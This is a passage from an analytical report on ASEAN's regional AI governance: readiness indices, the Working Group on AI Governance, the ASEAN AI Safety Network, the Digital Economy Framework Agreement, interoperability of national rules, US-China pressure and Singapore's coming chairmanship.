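- Public grants and joint funding with companies could help start-ups develop tools against AI abuse, such as software that detects deepfakes.

Templates look the most promising for the smallest firms. A tax deduction is worth little to a firm that makes no profit, and a matching grant requires the firm to find its own share first. Once ASEAN has written a template, another firm can use it at almost no extra cost. A template can help with contracts and records, but it cannot test a model. Subsidies depend on public budgets, and the governments whose firms need the most help tend to have the least to spend. Singapore pledged S$150 million in 2025 to help firms adopt AI, on top of more than S$1 billion over five years for its AI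 industry.

### Comparing governments with businesses

Fong suspected that a well-prepared government does not guarantee well-prepared firms, and compared two indices from 2023 to check. The consultancy Oxford Insights scored governments, technology sectors, and data and infrastructure. Singapore led Southeast Asia on all three, followed overall by Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Cisco's index sorted firms into four categories, from fully prepared "pacesetters" and moderately prepared "chasers" to "followers" and "laggards". Ranking countries by their share of firms in the top two categories gives a very different order.

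| Country | Pacesetters | Chasers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 20% | 51% | 71% |
| Vietnam | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| Thailand | 20% | 44% | 64% |
| Philippines | 17% | 44% | 61% |
| Singapore | 13% | 35% | 48% |
| Malaysia | 13% | 33% | 46% |

Singapore and Malaysia rank last on this measure, although Oxford Insights ranked their governments near the top. Fong infers that firms can be behind or ahead of their governments, and that anyone putting the Guide into practice should assess both firms and governments.

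The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, as Fong's footnote makes clear. It shows that large firms' confidence about AI did not follow the ranking of their governments. Cisco asked business leaders responsible for AI how prepared they thought their organisations were, and did not test the answers. A manager in Singapore may give a lower rating than one in Jakarta because the company has more ambitious plans or stricter regulators, even if its systems are better. Cisco also surveyed only organisations with at least 500 employees, so the figures don't cover the MSMEs that Fong worries about most. Governance was only one of the six things Cisco measured, so a firm could score well overall because of its computing power and strategy without being ready to follow the Guide.

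Newer editions of both indices have appeared. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank 195 governments in the corrected version of the Oxford Insights index for 2025. Singapore is 7th, followed by Thailand (34th), Malaysia (38th), the Philippines (43rd), Vietnam (45th) and Indonesia (46th). Brunei is 97th, Cambodia 118th, Laos 125th, Myanmar 173rd and Timor-Leste 179th. Oxford Insights used to measure how ready governments were to use AI in public services. It now uses new indicators to measure how far they can use AI to benefit the public, so changes in rank since 2023 are not evidence of progress or decline.

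In the new edition, Vietnam scores 88 out of 100 for governance, which covers AI principles, the public sector's own practices and compliance with regulation. The Philippines scores 83, and Malaysia and Singapore 78 each. Singapore's advantage comes from other areas, especially infrastructure and the ability to manage the social and security risks of AI. Brunei, a high-income country, scores only 35 for governance, below Cambodia and Laos. Income is therefore a poor guide to the governance score, whereas in Fong's World Bank figures the richer groups had much stronger institutions. Vietnam received its score before its AI law took effect, so the score cannot reflect how well the government enforces that law.

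Cisco (2025) classed about 13% of firms worldwide as pacesetters. Digital Watch's *New Cisco study shows most companies aren't AI-ready* gives shares of 16% for Southeast Asia, 23% for Indonesia and 21% for Thailand. Malaysia SME (2025) gives 16% for Malaysia, and BusinessWorld's *Twelve percent of Philippine firms identified as AI 'Pacesetters', says Cisco* gives 12% for the Philippines. Compared with 2023, the share rose by three percentage points in both Indonesia and Malaysia and by one in Thailand, but fell by five in the Philippines.

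These changes may be due to chance. Frontier Enterprise's *AI-readiness a big boost to bringing pilots to production* reports that Cisco surveyed 8,039 people in 30 markets. That is an average of about 270 per market, and with a random sample of that size, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

### Whether AI will widen the gaps

Joanne Lin, a senior fellow at the institute, told The Straits Times in October 2025 that AI was "more likely to widen gaps in South-east Asia" in the near term. Countries start with different levels of reliable power, affordable internet, cloud computing, digital skills and data governance, so Lin expects the advanced economies to become more productive sooner. Gains elsewhere will be slower and patchier because firms outside the big cities, or without a multinational's backing, will find AI harder to adopt. Jayant Menon, a visiting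 senior fellow at the institute, agrees and adds that poorer countries' schools and universities will struggle to prepare workers.

Investment supports this forecast. Singapore has attracted US$8.4 billion of venture capital for AI, three-quarters of ASEAN's total. But a 2024 study by the online retailer Lazada and the research firm Kantar found that 42% of online sellers in Indonesia and Vietnam already used AI tools, compared with 39% in Singapore and 26% in Malaysia. Sellers can use chatbots made elsewhere, so a country can have high adoption without a local AI industry. The study did not measure how much sellers gained from the tools, so it does not refute Lin's forecast about productivity.

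Fast adoption has benefits, but it can also make the Guide harder to carry out. A seller can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but needs more time and skill to check its answers and protect customers' data. Sellers who catch up in using AI could therefore still fall further behind in safeguards.

Lin thinks ASEAN can close part of the economic gap through joint initiatives such as the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). But broadband access and computer literacy will depend on each country's own development plan.

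## ASEAN's capacity to coordinate

ASEAN's members can coordinate on AI at three levels. They can share information, make their national rules interoperable, or act as one bloc by taking on the same commitments or negotiating jointly with outsiders.

Suppose a Malaysian start-up sells software that screens job applicants. If governments only share information, Vietnamese officials may learn from Malaysia that the software rejects too many older people. If the rules are interoperable, Vietnam also accepts most of the tests the start-up has already run at home. If ASEAN acts as a bloc, all eleven governments hold such software to one standard, or jointly press a foreign developer to disclose how the underlying model works. Each step leaves governments less freedom to decide for themselves.

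### What Fong and Ngo proposed

In 2024 Fong thought it would be "extremely challenging" for all members to make significant progress together, because their institutions differed widely and their AI policies were at different stages. She still supported the Working Group on AI Governance that the Guide had proposed. She advised choosing a few priorities based on how much harm an AI use could do, setting milestones for a fixed period, and tracking each member's progress. Members would still decide what to put first and how binding to make it.

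Fong also suggested regional sandboxes, supervised trials in which regulators from several countries could see where their rules conflict before a product reaches the public.

Ngo Di Lan, writing in Fulcrum the same year, wanted each government to appoint an AI ambassador to the Working Group. The ambassadors would monitor progress, deal with ASEAN's outside partners, promote AI governance at home and raise domestic concerns at the regional level. This proposal complements Fong's plan, which sets the group's agenda but leaves open who in each capital would act on the group's decisions. An ambassador could act on them only with some authority over other ministries, since a health ministry, for example, would not otherwise have to change its purchasing rules.

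| Proposal | Author | Level of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange experience, including views on ethics | Fong | Sharing information |
| Track members' readiness and progress | Fong | Sharing information |
| AI ambassadors | Ngo | Sharing information; acting as a bloc when they deal with outside partners |
| Regional sandboxes | Fong | Interoperable rules |
| More ASEAN templates, such as model contract clauses | Fong | Interoperable rules |
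| Binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk uses | Ngo | Acting as a bloc |

Most of these proposals stop short of joint action, which is consistent with Fong's forecast. One of her examples shows that ASEAN can manage the easiest level of coordination. Singapore funds and hosts a regional computer emergency response team, which governments use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The digital ministers' joint statement of January 2026 reported that all member states had joined the team's information-sharing platform (ASEAN, 2026). Sending a warning takes little effort and doesn't require any country to change its laws, so this success is weak evidence that ASEAN can align its AI rules.

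### The Working Group since 2024

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) chairs the Working Group, which supports ASEAN's senior digital officials. In January 2025 the digital ministers widened the group's mandate to leading and coordinating all major AI initiatives in ASEAN. According to IMDA, the group writes regional frameworks and standards, develops assessments for particular industries, conducts joint research and trains officials.

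The group's main output is the Expanded Guide. By September 2025 the group had also met five times, held a seminar with Microsoft, and held a course for policy leaders with Google and a Singapore university. The companies bring expertise that many governments lack, but they have an interest in light rules for their own products.

The group has therefore done a good deal to share information, but there is less evidence of the programme that Fong recommended. IMDA's list of tasks includes following new technology, but not checking how far each member has implemented the guides. Regional sandboxes and ambassadors are not on the list either. The group has the power to write "implementation roadmaps", so it could add milestones without a new mandate.

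The ministers gave the Working Group mixed signals in January 2026. In Hanoi they adopted a declaration that, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration*, calls for policy harmonisation under the group's leadership. At the same meeting they noted recommendations, drawn from talks with industry, that ASEAN describes as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks". Governments may choose the actions that suit their priorities and readiness, and if the eleven governments each choose differently, their policies will not become much more alike.

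### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN's leaders declared in October 2025 that they would establish the ASEAN AI Safety Network. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards, with universities, companies and civil society taking part. Like the guides, it is voluntary and non-binding, as CADE notes. The leaders left ministers to work out the operating rules and a lasting source of funding, and assigned Malaysia to prepare a proposal.

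Malaysia moved quickly to host the ASEAN AI Safety Network's secretariat. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported in January that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that the digital ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration. Choosing a host country does not settle who will pay for research or for help to poorer members. The ministers' statement from that month commits governments to making the Network operational but gives no budget or starting date.

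Progress since then has been slow. ASEAN called the Network "newly established" in the same January statement. But six months later, and nine months after the leaders' declaration, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), said in Shanghai in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that ASEAN would formally establish it before the end of the year.

The Network's tasks also overlap with those of the Working Group, which already exchanges knowledge and conducts research. ASEAN wants the two to complement each other. One sensible division would be for the Network to do technical work, such as testing models in Southeast Asian languages, and for the Working Group to turn the results into policy. Without a division like this, small governments would have to send the same few specialists to both.

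### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

DEFA has moved further, with negotiations running from September 2023 to May 2026 and ministers signing the agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It covers digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. It enters into force on 13 May 2027, 180 days after the signing.

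DEFA shows that ASEAN members can make binding commitments in an area that includes AI. It is mainly a trade agreement, though, so it does not quite refute Fong's 2023 forecast that no regional AI policy would be binding.

It is less clear how much the agreement binds member states on AI. GovInsider's *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?* reports that Hazremi Hamid, who works on AI governance at the ASEAN Secretariat, said before the signing that the drafters were embedding the Guide's seven principles in the agreement. That would put voluntary principles in a binding text, but a binding treaty can still contain weak clauses. A government that promised to require bias tests for hiring software would have to act, while one that promised to cooperate on fairness could meet its obligation by holding a workshop. Kao spoke of "cooperation in emerging technologies, with particular focus on AI",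 which seems closer to the second kind of promise.

DEFA also allows for unequal readiness by letting countries that are ready start a project together and others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would keep ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member. He gave the example of data transfers in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy and national security. The same method could work for AI if, for example, Singapore and Malaysia agreed to accept each other's test reports. But Laos or Timor-Leste might later have to join on terms that others had written.

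Gan hopes to have the first projects ready when the agreement takes effect. He named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as candidates. These would help AI companies as they would any other exporter, but none concerns AI governance.

### Whether shared principles make rules interoperable

In her 2026 Fulcrum article, Fong is more optimistic about alignment than she was in 2024. She observes that most national frameworks in the region draw on the same international sources: the OECD's AI principles, the EU's ethics guidelines, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and ISO standards. Governments that borrow from the same documents end up with similar principles, even without negotiating. Fong also expects DEFA to bring operational standards closer together.

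She is probably right about the principles, but similar principles may not lead to interoperable rules. Even if every government in the region agrees that hiring software should be fair, the Malaysian start-up still needs to know whether its software counts as high-risk, which tests it must pass, who checks them and who pays if the software causes harm. Vietnam classifies systems by impact, while Thailand and Indonesia plan to work sector by sector, so the same software could be high-risk in one country but not in another.

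Fong's own findings from 2024 are evidence of this problem. Indonesia had voluntary guidelines for businesses only, Singapore had them for organisations in general, Malaysia's also addressed users, and Thailand was considering mandatory standards. Fong warned that such differences could make interoperability harder. Liu's comparison of four countries suggests the same. Shared sources give officials a common vocabulary, which makes common rules easier to negotiate, but officials still have to negotiate them.

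ASEAN's work on personal data is a useful model for coordinating AI rules. ASEAN and China are preparing a guide that matches ASEAN's model contract clauses with China's standard contract, so that companies can see which terms satisfy both sides and which they must add. A similar guide for AI could set out countries' risk classes side by side and list the test reports that more than one regulator accepts. A start-up might then need one bias test and a short supplement for each country, instead of a new test each time. International standards could reduce this work further, but only where regulators formally agree to accept them.

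### Fragmentation and unequal readiness

The Lowy Institute sees three possible futures for ASEAN's approach. The voluntary principles could mature into common norms, members could align separately with the EU, the United States or China, or ASEAN's framework could mix with foreign ones. The borrowing Fong describes looks most like the mixed outcome. To avoid fragmentation, the Lowy Institute recommends a regional review mechanism to check whether members apply the principles consistently, national AI offices, and financial help for countries that are behind.

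Hamid warns that fragmentation can let companies exploit the weakest rules in the region. Only eight ASEAN members have data protection laws, so a lender could, for example, process its customers' data in a country without one and use the results elsewhere. Hamid also argues that a failure in one country can spread through a connected digital economy.

*Beyond the Matrix*, by Hpone Thit Htoo, a research intern at CSIS, makes a similar point about data centres. Htoo cites a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and used American chips there that the United States bars from export to China. This is good evidence that gaps in oversight attract outsiders, but it concerns export controls. A regional ethics guide, even a stricter one, would not have stopped the engineers.

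Htoo also thinks that unequal readiness may make uniform regulation "impractical, if not impossible", which supports Fong's caution more than it supports binding rules. ASEAN has not engaged as a bloc in global AI bodies and so risks receiving norms written by others, an objection that is harder to answer. Kao has since spoken for ASEAN at the Shanghai meeting, but that does not establish a common negotiating position.

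Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that it keeps every member involved. The Lowy Institute and Jose Miguelito Enriquez, in an essay for Nachiappan (2026), *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, both accept this. Enriquez points out that six countries account for nearly 98% of ASEAN's digital economy. Rules written for those six could leave the others further behind, and binding rules that a government cannot enforce would achieve little. But Enriquez concedes that national ambitions can easily override regional goals when nobody enforces the rules. Enriquez therefore wants ASEAN to evaluate how far members follow its recommendations, and suggests that the Working Group could help align their policies with regional goals.

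One defender and one critic of the approach want much the same thing. A flexible approach can still include a review, because each government could report on targets it had chosen itself. For example, Cambodia might promise to pass its data protection law, and Singapore might promise to publish results from its testing tools. The review would carry no penalty, but governments might still resist it because ASEAN's members avoid criticising each other's domestic policies and an annual report would make a missed target hard to ignore.

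### Pressure from the United States and China

Joint action is hardest where members have different ties to outside powers. Fong argues that China has had little success in spreading its ideas on AI governance in Southeast Asia, but much more in supplying the technology. Chinese language models are often cheaper than their rivals, and many are open-source, so companies can adapt them. By Fong's figures, their share of global usage rose from 13% at the start of 2025 to about 30% at the end. Meanwhile, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

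Malaysia is Fong's main example. In May 2025 it announced that its "sovereign" AI system, hardware and software meant to be under national control, used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that, Fong says, discourages it from giving preferential economic cooperation to a country that endangers essential US interests. If Malaysia did so, US tariffs on its goods could return to 24%.

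The clause concerns trade, and nothing in Fong's account suggests that it stops Malaysia from following the Guide. It could still affect regional coordination if ASEAN negotiated a joint AI programme with China, because Malaysia might have to weigh its share of the benefits against the risk of higher tariffs. Under the consensus rule, one worried member could hold up the programme for everyone. Fong's example illustrates this possibility but does not show that it has happened.

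ASEAN has so far mostly avoided choosing between the United States and China by working with both, as well as with other partners. In January 2026 its digital ministers endorsed separate work plans with China, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia. The American plan includes AI and support for implementing DEFA. The ministers also welcomed progress on digital cooperation with China and noted the creation of a joint AI industry centre. Such plans consist largely of training, dialogue and shared projects, which do not commit ASEAN to either side.

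This balance may become harder to keep because China now wants to cooperate on more than technology. In Shanghai, Kao told the Chinese hosts that ASEAN and China had a strong foundation for closer coordination on standards and safety norms. Shah (2026) reports in *AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN and China* that China proposed making 2027 the Year of ASEAN-China AI Cooperation at the November 2026 summit in Manila. Singapore called for closer AI cooperation with China. Fong had suggested in February that the spread of Chinese models might lead to more interest in China's governance ideas. These statements fit her forecast, though diplomatic courtesy could explain much of their warmth.

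### Singapore's turn as chair

Singapore takes over the ASEAN chair from the Philippines in 2027. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, set out its plans for AI in June 2026 (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). The main priority is to help more small and medium-sized firms use AI. Singapore will also invest in shared resources, including language models, governance toolkits and training. It will try to ease cross-border data flows and align members' approaches to AI governance.

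Teo warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", in which a country tries to own everything from chips to applications. Teo would rather countries focus on governing AI well and keeping a choice of technology partners. This approach is more realistic for most of ASEAN than building a complete national system. It also suits Singapore, which has tools to offer its neighbours. One is SEA-LION, an open-source model trained on Southeast Asian languages and downloaded more than 200,000 times.

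Shared toolkits could do more for interoperability than another declaration. If regulators in several countries used the same test for bias, they would have less reason to make a company repeat it. But other governments would have to trust a test that Singapore had designed, and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Singapore has unusual influence over this work because IMDA led the development of the Guide and chairs the Working Group. That continuity lets it see projects through, but its neighbours may want a larger part in writing the next tools. Teo seemed aware of this, and called the plans "ASEAN's agenda" and not just Singapore's.

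The digital ministers next meet in Brunei in January 2027, four months before DEFA takes effect. They could use the meeting to settle any open questions about the Safety Network's budget and to add an AI project to DEFA's first round.
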